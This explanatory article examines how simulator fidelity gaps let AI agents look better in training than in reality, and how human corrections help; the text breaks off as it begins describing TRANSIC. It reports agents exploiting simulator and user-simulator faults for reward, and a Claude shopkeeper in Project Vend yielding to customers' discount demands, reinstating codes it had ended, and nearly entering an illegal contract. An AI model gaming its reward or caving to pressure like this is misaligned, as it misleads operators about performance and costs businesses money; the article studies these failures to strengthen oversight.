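# Human oversight and deployment safeguards for agents trained in imperfect simulators

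## What is a simulator fidelity gap, and why does training exploit it?

A simulator is a program that stands in for a real task. Developers train and test many AI agents in simulators, from robot arms and driverless cars to customer-service assistants, because simulated practice is cheap and breaks nothing. No simulator behaves exactly like the real task. The difference is the *fidelity gap*, which roboticists have studied since the late 1990s under the name "reality gap". An agent often does worse in the world than in the simulator, and sometimes it damages equipment or endangers people. Developers therefore have people correct the agent, check its scores with real trials and supervise it at work. How much of that help an agent needs depends on what its simulator gets wrong and how those errors affect what the agent learns.

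### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. For example, a robot arm that has to push a peg into a hole reads its sensors several times a second, and a neural network turns the readings into the next small movement. The rule that chooses each action from what the agent observes is its *policy*. The *reward* is a number that scores how well the task is going at each step, and reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward.

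In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained such an arm entirely in a physics simulator, for holes with as little as 0.02 mm of clearance. Their policy receives the position of the fingertips relative to the hole, the arm's estimated speed, the force on the fingertips and the previous action. It outputs a small shift and turn fifteen times a second. The reward rises as the peg lines up with the hole, and downward movement adds more reward when the alignment is better. Reaching certain depths adds a bonus.

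A language-model agent on a shop's help desk fits the same description. It observes the customer's messages and the results of its database searches. Its actions are replies and commands, such as issuing a refund. Its reward might be 1 if the order records are right at the end of the conversation and 0 otherwise. Real customers would not sit through thousands of failed practice conversations, so developers have a second language model, called a *user simulator*, play the customer.

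Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, distinguish two kinds of simulator: physics simulations, which keep an explicit record of the scene's state, and world models, which are neural networks trained on data to predict what happens next. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, adds that engineers can usually trace an error in a physics engine to a parameter, a solver setting or a missing mechanism, whereas an error in a learned model is spread across its weights.

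A policy trained in a simulator with a large fidelity gap can still work well in reality, provided it does not depend on the details that the simulator gets wrong. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) separates the difference between the simulator and reality from the *performance gap*, which is the absolute difference between a policy's expected total reward in each.

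### Where the gap comes from

Some of the errors are in how simulators model sensors. Simple renderers leave out lens flare and the distortion that a camera's shutter causes during fast motion, and real depth sensors fail to detect shiny surfaces that simulated ones detect perfectly. Many simulators also add random noise of one fixed size, while real sensor noise changes with distance, temperature, lighting and the surface in view. A robot arm that relies on a real sensor may therefore carry out the right plan a few millimetres from the right place.

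Contact physics matters most for the peg. Real materials deform under pressure, friction varies with speed, and two surfaces can switch between sticking and slipping. Simulators use simpler models of all this so that they can run fast. MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, treats contact as slightly soft and lets bodies overlap a little. This is harmless for many tasks, but *Physical AI* points out that in a tight hole, a simulated part can slide into place where the real part would bind. A case like this, which passes in the simulator but fails in reality, is a *false clearance*. Most simulators also let a motor deliver its torque instantly, while real motors lag, their electronics add further delay, and a sagging battery lowers the available force just when the robot accelerates.

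Software agents face a fidelity gap too. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that programmers build from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. In simulation, the engine controls the clock and the order in which agents act, so a run can be repeated exactly. After deployment, the operating system decides the order, messages cross a real network, and the clock cannot be paused. A refund service that always answers immediately in the simulator may time out on a busy afternoon, and the help-desk agent has never had to decide whether to resend the command. Safeguards can also widen the gap. Engineers commonly put virtual walls around a real robot but leave them out of the simulator, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, so the policy first encounters them after deployment.

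People are harder to simulate than motors. Robot simulators usually represent people as simplified figures with preset movements and basic reactions, and a policy can come to rely on those reactions. The help-desk agent could likewise come to rely on a simulated customer who never loses patience and always has the order number ready.

A simulator also contains only the situations that someone built into it or that its data included. Rare events are the most likely to be missing. *Physical AI* warns that world models trained mostly on recordings of successful demonstrations tend to predict that actions will succeed.

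Last, the success check may measure the wrong thing. *Physical AI* gives the example of a check that passes an insertion because the peg reached the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. A help-desk check that reads only the order records would pass an agent that issued the correct refund but told the customer something false. Better physics or a more lifelike simulated customer would not fix this. Someone has to compare what the check counts as success with the outcome the task was meant to produce.

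### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, shows how far errors of even a fraction of a per cent per step can add up.

Let e be the per-step error, which is the share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next state (the total variation distance), taken at the state and action where this share is largest. Let R be the highest reward for a single step, and suppose that the simulator gets the rewards exactly right and that they all lie between 0 and R. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by g^t, where the discount g is a number below 1. A policy's *value* is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, which cannot exceed R/(1 − g).

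The argument then takes three steps. At any moment the simulator sends the agent to a wrong state with probability at most e. The most that this can cost is the entire remaining future, worth R/(1 − g), multiplied by g because that future starts one step later. The same thing can happen at every step, and the discounted steps add up to 1/(1 − g). Multiplying these together gives the bound:

|value in the simulator − value in reality| ≤ g × e × R / (1 − g)²

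*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the same bound with an extra term for errors in the reward.

With g = 0.99 and R = 1, a policy's value lies between 0 and 100. If e = 0.001, or one step in a thousand, the simulated value can be wrong by up to 9.9. At e = 0.01 the bound is 99, almost the full range of possible values. Long tasks are especially sensitive to simulator error because the denominator is squared. At g = 0.999, values run up to 1,000, and an error of 0.001 gives a bound of 999.

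Part of this pessimism comes from double counting. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observed that the classic proof adds newly misplaced probability at every step, so the total can exceed 1. They instead tracked the overlap between simulated and real states, which gives a bound of 1/(1 − g) − 1/(1 − g(1 − e)) when rewards are exact and R = 1. In the example, this bound is about 9.0 for e = 0.001 and 49.7 for e = 0.01.

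Lobel and Parr also constructed a case that reaches those figures, so nobody can improve on them without further assumptions. In one world, the agent collects a reward of 1 at every step forever. The other world is the same, except that at each step the agent has a probability e of falling into a state that gives no reward and has no exit. For the robot arm, this would be a 1% chance per step of a permanent jam that the simulator leaves out, which would halve the value. Most real errors are milder, since an arm that slips can usually try again. The lemma describes the worst case, and how close a task comes to it depends largely on whether the agent can recover.

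*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that is more useful for thinking about training. Its constant is twice as large, but its error is averaged over the states and actions that the policy reaches in the simulator. The gap can therefore be large only if the policy spends time where the simulator is wrong. Because training determines the policy, it also determines which of the simulator's errors count toward the bound.

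### How optimisation selects for errors

Suppose a developer has ten policies that would each succeed in exactly 60% of real attempts. The simulator is unbiased, but it scores each policy with an independent error drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The developer picks the policy with the highest score. The highest of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score overstates its real success rate by about 7.7 points. With a hundred candidates, the overstatement grows to about 12.5 points.

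Equal policies are a special case. If real success also varied among the ten, again with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's real success would be about 5.4 points above average, and its simulated score would still be about 5.4 points too high. So choosing by simulated score can be reasonable even when the score is not a reliable estimate of real success.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this excess the simulation optimisation bias. They consider a simulator whose settings, such as masses and friction, are randomly sampled. The bias is the expected score of the best policy for the sampled settings, measured on those same settings, minus the highest average score any single policy could achieve over all possible settings. It is never negative, even when the errors in the settings are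 unbiased. The expected score on the sampled settings falls or stays the same as the number of samples grows.

Reinforcement learning searches much harder than a developer choosing among ten candidates. Each update moves the policy towards higher simulated reward, whether that reward comes from skill or from a fault in the program. Some faults, such as contacts that stick when they should slide or small spurious kicks from rounding errors, occur reliably in the same places, so a policy that uses them once can use them every time. *Physical AI* recommends replaying a sample of successful runs with a smaller time step or a stricter solver and throwing out any behaviour that stops working. This is an easy way to test for numerical faults, but it would not reveal an incorrect friction coefficient.

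*IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) addressed a fault of this kind in robotic assembly. Simulated parts can pass slightly through each other, so a policy can earn reward for insertions that no real arm could perform. The team measured the deepest overlap in each training episode, discarded episodes with more than 1 mm of overlap, and gave the others less weight the more the parts overlapped. They then tested each trained policy in 5,000 simulated trials. Success never exceeded 40% with one or neither of these two measures, but reached 85–88% with both. Because these scores come from a simulator, they show that the arm learned better when training discounted unreliable episodes, but do not measure how much of the gap closed.

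The help-desk agent can exploit its simulated user in an equivalent way, which *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls user-simulator hacking. The paper compares two agents trained with the same language model playing the user, one at a low temperature, which made the user's replies predictable, and one at a higher temperature, which made them more varied. The agent trained with the predictable user earned more reward and earned it sooner, but its performance deteriorated when other language models played the user. The agent trained with the more varied user held up better, which suggests that the other agent's higher training score was a sign of overfitting. Since the substitute users were also language models, the experiment does not show how either agent would perform with people.

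### Domain randomisation

Varying the simulated user is a limited form of *domain randomisation*, the most common remedy that needs no person to correct or supervise the agent. The developer chooses a range of values for each uncertain property of the simulator, such as friction, and the program draws new values from those ranges at the start of every practice episode. Training then optimises one policy for average reward across all the draws, so a trick that works only at one exact friction value adds little to that average.

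Ma and colleagues applied this to the peg in several layers:

- In each episode they changed the starting positions and added a fixed error to the reported position of the hole, so that the policy had to find the hole by touch when the coordinates were off.
- They drew new values for the friction of peg and hole, the stiffness of the arm's controller and the size of the error below which the controller does not react, and held them constant until the episode ended.
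- They added fresh noise to the position, speed and force readings at every step.
- They multiplied the force reading by a random factor for the whole episode, and in some episodes set it to zero, because simulated and real force sensors respond differently.

One policy trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg succeeded in 152 of 160 real insertions across eight tasks it had never practised, including USB connectors, power plugs and a gear. This is strong evidence that a policy can cross the gap without practising on the real task. It does not show how much randomisation contributed, since the main comparisons concern force sensing and reward design. Force sensing clearly helped a lot. On a real L-shaped hole, policies with it succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, and policies without it in 6. A person also helped by guiding the arm by hand to record where each hole was.

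Randomisation covers only what the developer thought to vary. If every version of the simulator lacks a mechanism, the policy never trains with it, however wide the ranges are. Very wide ranges also tend to produce cautious policies, and a range that includes the true value helps little if the program almost never draws that value. A policy can also do well on average but badly under particular conditions. When Ma and colleagues misreported the position of a hexagonal hole by 2–3 mm, the arm succeeded in 11 of 15 attempts. Randomisation also doesn't correct a faulty success check, because the same check is used in every draw.

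### System identification

*System identification* adjusts the simulator instead of the policy. Engineers move the real arm through chosen motions and record the commands and the responses. They replay the same commands in the simulator and measure how much the simulated motion differs from the recorded one. They adjust mass, friction, delay and similar parameters until the two agree, check the fit on motions they did not use for fitting, and retrain the policy. A Bayesian version keeps a distribution of plausible parameter values instead of a single best fit, and engineers can use that distribution to set the ranges for domain randomisation.

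The two methods work well together, and there is some evidence that an exact copy is the wrong target. *Physical AI* describes an experiment in which policies trained on loose variations of a real scene succeeded in that scene 90% of the time, compared with 25% for policies trained on one faithful replica.

Identification depends on which motions engineers choose. They learn little about how quickly a motor responds from slow movement through empty air, or about sliding friction from a grasp that never slips. Different combinations of motor strength and payload can produce nearly the same motion, so a simulator may match its data with the wrong values and fail at another speed or load. Wear and temperature also change the real values after the measurement. Engineers simulating a customer don't even have a short list of physical constants to fit.

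Tuning a simulator's parameters cannot add a mechanism that the simulator leaves out. *Physical AI* describes a hypothetical case in which robots that open drawers in office kitchens keep stalling at one site, although the approach and the grasp look correct in the logs. The drawer opens easily in the rebuilt simulation, which lacks the real drawer's soft-close damper and catch. Adjusting friction would only disguise the error, and engineers discover what is missing only when they pull on the real drawer with a force sensor.

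## How far does simulated success overstate real success?

An agent trained in a simulator with a flaw, such as a missing damper or an overly patient customer, may lose most of its simulated success in reality or almost none. To measure the loss, developers can run *paired trials*, in which an agent attempts the same task once in the simulator and once in reality. For a help-desk agent, people replace the user simulator, while the agent, the database and the success check stay the same. Two research groups did this in early 2026, both using the τ-bench benchmark.

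### People in place of simulated customers

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks, such as returning an order, and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a booking. The customer gets a goal and some personal details, and the agent gets a database and a set of company rules. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the expected state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 US adults to play customers talking to an agent that ran on GPT-5.2. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, and 77.8% of the time with the most favourable one. A developer relying on that simulator would expect about 22 failures per hundred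 conversations, when the agent would fail about 36 times with people.

The simulated customers differed from people in four ways:

- **Style.** Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used words such as "please" or "sorry" in 49.0% of its messages, and people did so in 15.3%.
- **Information.** Simulated customers tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers all at once. A person returning an air purifier typed a bare name and ZIP code, gave the rest when asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o completed the same return in three.
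- **Clarification.** GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did. UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned to imitate users, did so less than half as often as people and sounded certain about ten times as often.
- **Reaction to errors.** People were more likely to complain or accuse. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, against 8.4% for people. These counts cover all messages, including those where the agent had made no mistake, so they are a rough guide to how each customer responds to one.

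Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements in a *User-Sim Index*, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the plain average of six scores. Four of the scores cover behaviour, and each averages the results for a group of habits. To compare a habit such as politeness, they double the smaller of the two rates, divide by the sum of both, and multiply by 100. GPT-4o's politeness scores 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. The fifth score measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The sixth measures how closely the agent's success rates match across groups of tasks of similar difficulty.

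The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while groups of people compared with one another in the same way scored 92.7. DeepSeek lost the most points on style, where it scored 45.1, but style includes habits such as using dashes, which probably have little effect on whether a refund goes through. GPT-4o scored 71.2 overall, yet its average error in success rates was 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people. A developer who only wants to predict success should therefore look at the outcome score before the index.

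More capable models did not reliably make better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and lighter model, scored 74.7, ahead of GPT-5 at 72.4. Within the GPT series, however, fidelity rose with capability. Four models fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behaviour did not close the gap either.

Telling the simulator to act more like a person had mixed results. On 50 tasks, instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration cut its rate of polite messages from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the simulator then expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, about twice the human rate, and its error in predicting success grew from 18 to 29 points.

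The human participants were imperfect stand-ins for real customers too, because they were acting out someone else's problem. A language model screened out conversations in which they seemed to play the part badly, which probably removed some of the confused or careless behaviour that real customers show. If so, the gap for a deployed agent could be larger than the one in the study.

### Ratings and the success check

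Some developers also ask a language model to rate the conversation. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and the agent's overall performance by 18%. But it gave slightly lower ratings than people did for whether the agent had completed the task, so lowering all its scores would make those ratings less accurate.

Participants' judgments differed from the database check in both directions. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Sometimes the participants were wrong, since a customer may be pleased with a refund that company rules forbid. But the check can also be wrong, because it can reject a valid solution that its designers did not expect. The 63.6% and 77.8% are both pass rates on this check, so the difference between them is a poor measure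 of how much less satisfied real customers would be.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an audit in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline tasks. Replacing simulated customers with people would not fix those tasks. Caban suggests that losses of validity in task design, simulation and scoring multiply. If the three stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, only 42% remains. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, and it is hard to apply to a single success rate because errors from different stages can also cancel.

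### Errors in both directions

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They first changed only the simulated customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time across the 115 retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A change of simulator can therefore be mistaken for a nearly 9-point improvement in the agent.

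They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for a smaller set of 18 tasks. They had run each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as the customer and picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants. The simulated average on these tasks is 50% because of how the tasks were chosen, so the simulator overstated success by about five points. The figures of 67% and above come from a different set of tasks and are not comparable with the 45.2%.

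This average is modest because much larger errors in opposite directions largely cancel. Simulation understated the agent's performance on the tasks where it never succeeded in simulation, since it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans on those tasks. It overstated performance on the tasks where the agent succeeded in three of five simulated runs, where the agent's success rate with the Americans was only 39.0%. Seshadri and colleagues found an average error of 15.1 points regardless of direction.

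Part of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the team chose them, because an agent can fail a task five times through bad luck. If the tasks' true simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a task with no successes in five runs would have an expected true rate of about 14%, which would account for nearly half of the 30.8 points. For a task with three successes, the expected rate would be about 57%. That still leaves an overstatement of 18 points, so luck is a much weaker explanation for the moderately hard tasks. With only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could shift either result considerably.

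The errors also depended on who the customer was. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 55 and over, success rates for the same two groups were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A single correction to the simulated score would therefore leave it too high for some customers and too low for others.

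A simulator overstates success when it leaves out a difficulty, such as a customer who cannot find the order number, and understates success when it adds a difficulty that real users don't present. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised simulators, and the agent did worse with each of them than with people. They attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated role-playing instructions. UserLM-8B, for instance, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

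Simulators can also leave out help that real users give. In one airline task, the agent found the wrong reservation and the human user refused to go on with it. In the same task, GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised and suggested something else for the agent to do. A blunt refusal, though unpleasant, can stop an agent from changing the wrong booking.

For a policy trained in the same simulator, overstatement is the likelier error, because training favours behaviour that exploits the simulator's faults.

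Simulated and real conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the failures with people. The customer alone was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of those with people. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on how the agent carries out commands, and might never see the misunderstandings that caused most failures with people.

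### Simulated patients

Such misunderstandings do more harm in medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford report a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, named conditions that might explain it, and chose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some could consult a language model, and a control group used whatever sources they would normally use at home.

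When given the full description, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Participants who consulted the same models named one less than 35% of the time, and they were no better than the control group at choosing what to do. When a language model played the patient instead, it named a relevant condition about 61% of the time. This interactive simulation came closer to the human result than the direct test did, but it still overstated human success by roughly 26 points.

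Participants often left out important symptoms. The model mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but many participants did not include it in their final answer. A simulated patient reads every reply in full and rarely misses the important line, so it can imitate a halting conversation without reproducing how often people leave the condition out of their final answer.

The three models in the trial, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all date from the spring of 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how people would fare with the models of late 2026. The newer models may ask better questions and state their advice more clearly, which would help with these problems. But medical exams and simulated patients can't settle whether they do, since both gave overly optimistic results in the trial.

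### Simulated shops and real ones

Some agents have to work for months, rather than the minutes a help-desk conversation lasts. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built *Vending-Bench* (2025) to measure how well agents work over long periods. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a small daily fee. A formula calculates sales from the price, the day of the week, the weather and the variety of products. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, while one person who played once finished with $844. Claude's worst run ended below the starting balance, so its unreliability was partly visible even in the simulator.

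In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the next model in the series, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. Among other mistakes, it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It gave discount codes to anyone who pressed for one. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, it announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

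The two shops differed in stock, prices and running time, so the difference in profit does not measure how far the simulator overstated real success. Comparing them does help identify what the simulator lacked. Vending-Bench customers only choose whether to buy and never talk to the agent, while the office customers could message it all day, and many immediately tried to make it misbehave. High scores in the simulated shop therefore gave no evidence about whether the agent could refuse a discount.

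The second part of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes how losing weeks largely disappeared. Newer models ran the shop, first Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. They had a customer database, a browser for checking prices, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. New instructions also made the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes.

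A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, so the chief executive shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses.

These changes overlapped, and customers also grew tired of haggling, so it is not possible to say exactly how much of the improvement came from the model, its tools or its customers. Selling below cost, though, was partly a tool problem, because the first agent could not reliably see what it had paid. Giving in to customers looks more like a problem with the model, and Anthropic suspects it came from training the model to be helpful. That weakness persisted in the second phase, when staff nearly talked both agents into an illegal contract for onions.

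Andon Labs opened larger shops in 2026. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes one in San Francisco where an agent named Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while people serve in the shop. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found in September that the store's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and that sales were far below the cost of running the model. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna also lost track of a staff policy it had written.

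A café in Stockholm has had similar trouble under an agent named Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in its first weeks the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and on some days ordered bread too late for sandwiches. Andon Labs suspects that earlier orders had dropped out of the text the model can process at once. If so, a better record of past orders might fix the problem without changing the model. Another mistake had more to do with knowledge of the premises. Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove, according to the company's account quoted in Willison (2026).

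In November, the café also had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and running the model often cost as much as the day's sales or more, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. The original Vending-Bench score counts cash and unsold stock but leaves out the cost of running the model. A shop like this one could therefore show a profit on the benchmark while losing money once that cost is included.

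The latest models have not done better in Andon Labs' new test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents start real online businesses. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five, with $1,000 for each business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent so little. Few new businesses recover their start-up costs in three days, so this is weak evidence about what the agents could earn in a year. The physical shops have run for longer, but without a similar shop run by a human, nobody can tell how much of the loss is the agent's fault.

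The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in November 2026 that gaps of this kind explain why AI's impact has been so uneven. The medical trial fits his argument well, because models that did very well alone gave the public little or no benefit. The help-desk results fit it only in part. Even with the easiest simulated customers, the GPT-5.2 agent failed more than a fifth of its tasks, and a more realistic simulator would not change that. The shops also had few customers and high running costs, and they depended on people to stack the shelves. Simulation gaps are probably one of several causes of uneven impact. Help desks, medical advice and a few shops are too small a sample to show that these gaps are the main cause. That would require measuring them across many occupations and checking whether AI has had less effect where they are wider.

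### Ranking policies with an inaccurate simulator

Developers often need to know only which of several policies is best, and for that a simulator can be useful even when its success rates are wrong. The best-known evidence comes from SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot tasks that Xuanlin Li, Kyle Hsu, Jiayuan Gu and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024). They tuned the simulated arm until its movements matched recordings of the real one, and pasted photographs of the real scene behind the simulated objects. They then compared policies in both settings. For picking up a drinks can, the success rates were:

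| Policy | Real arm | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, after 15% of training | 92% | 71% |
| RT-2-X | 91% | 79% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85% | 86% |
| RT-1-X | 76% | 57% |
| Octo-Base | 29% | 17% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13% | 3% |

The simulator understated five of the six success rates, two of them by about 20 percentage points. Yet the correlation between simulated and real success rates is 0.976, where 1 would mean they fit a rising straight line exactly. The researchers also calculated a *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, they identified the others that the simulator ranked incorrectly relative to it and recorded the largest difference in real success. The average over the six policies was 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. The simulator misranked some pairs of policies, but only pairs with similar real success.

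A correlation ignores any constant error. Suppose three policies succeed 50%, 60% and 70% of the time in reality, and a simulator gives them 70%, 80% and 90%. The correlation is 1 and the ranking is correct, although every simulated score is 20 points too high. When the size of the success rate matters, Caban recommends the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, which counts a constant error as disagreement and is only 0.33 in this example.

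The correlation in SIMPLER is also high largely because it includes the two weak policies, which any reasonable test would rank last. Among the top four, the correlation drops to about 0.62, and the best policy on the real arm comes third in the simulator. The real ranking of these four is itself uncertain, because with 75 real trials per policy, the difference between 92% and 85% success could easily be chance. A developer choosing between two good policies would learn much less from this simulator than the overall correlation of 0.976 suggests.

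Moreover, these policies learned from recordings of real robots and never trained in the simulator, so they had no chance to exploit its faults. This makes SIMPLER a favourable case. Among policies trained in a simulator, the one that ranks highest in simulation may do poorly on the real arm.

It is less clear whether user simulators rank help-desk agents correctly, because the two human studies of τ-bench each tested only one agent with human participants. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the ranking.

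A correct ranking of policies is enough to choose one, but not to decide how closely people must watch it. For RT-1 after 15% of training, the simulator predicted 29 failures in 100 attempts, but the real arm failed 8 times in 100. An operator who relied on that prediction would have assigned far too many people to stand by. The most favourable simulated customers in the τ-bench study overstated success, so an operator who relied on those results would have assigned too few.

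## How can a person's corrections teach an agent what its simulator got wrong?

A robot arm may stall at a real drawer because its simulator left out the soft-close damper. A person watching can take the controls and pull harder without knowing that the damper exists. If the arm learns from what the person did, it can open the drawer before anyone repairs the simulator. An *intervention* is a moment when a person takes over from the agent or stops it, and a *correction* is the action they take, recorded as training data. Methods for learning from corrections grew out of *imitation learning*, in which an agent learns by copying an expert, and much of their design addresses a weakness of plain copying.

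### Why copying demonstrations fails

In the simplest kind of imitation learning, an expert performs the task many times, and a neural network learns to predict the expert's action from each observation. The training data contains only situations the expert encountered. When the agent makes a small error, it ends up in a slightly different situation, where its next prediction is less reliable, so it tends to drift further from the situations in the data.

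*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes two video-game agents that failed in situations their experts' demonstrations didn't cover. In a racing game with a track that floats in space, the agent kept falling off however many laps the human expert added, because the laps were nearly identical and taught it little about recovering from its own mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the agent often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so the agent never learned what to do when it stood right next to one.

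The damage from an agent's departures from an expert's choices can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the agent departs from the expert's choice with probability e in situations the expert visits. After one departure, the agent may get every remaining step wrong, for a penalty of up to T. Since a departure can happen at any of the T steps, the extra penalty can reach e × T².

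With e = 0.01 and T = 100, this comes to 100, the highest possible cost for the whole task, so an agent that copies the expert correctly 99% of the time has no useful guarantee. The simulation lemma squares the length of the task for a similar reason: one error can spoil every later step. Typical cases are milder. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which each prediction builds on the previous one. At an error rate of 1%, his formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 predictions, whereas independent errors would give one.

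### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy, *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's actions in the situations that the agent reaches by itself:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the agent learns to copy the demonstrations.
2. The agent performs the task, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached.
3. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and returns to step 2.
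4. After several rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in a separate test.

Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most u × e × T, plus a constant that does not grow with T. If the expert always loses only one step in recovering, u is 1 and the main term is e × T. For e = 0.01 and T = 100, that is 1, compared with 100 for plain copying. If the expert loses five steps, it is 5. If the expert cannot undo the mistake, as when the agent has dropped a glass, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over plain copying disappears.

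The comparison favors DAgger a little too much because the two bounds measure e in different places. Plain copying needs a 1% error rate only on the expert's own path, while DAgger needs it across all the situations the agent gets into, which is more to learn. The agent managed this in the racing game, where each round added one lap, or about 1,000 recorded steps. After 15 rounds, it no longer fell off the track.

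### Letting the person decide when to take over

In DAgger, the expert has to steer while the agent is driving. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people do this badly because they rely on feeling the car respond. If the agent has control, or control switches between them at random, the expert's movements seem to have a delayed effect or none. The expert may then overcorrect, and the agent learns from those actions. Letting a half-trained policy drive a real car is also dangerous.

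In HG-DAgger, a "human-gated" version of DAgger, the agent drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then has full control until the car is safe again, and only the person's actions during this recovery are added to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the policy that had only copied demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. The test used five obstacle layouts, which is too few to separate HG-DAgger from DAgger, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further testing. Later work has mainly adopted HG-DAgger's division of labour, in which the person watches and takes full control when needed.

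### TRANSIC

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TRANSIC*, applied this division of labour to robot arms that had learned in a simulator. Their method has five steps:

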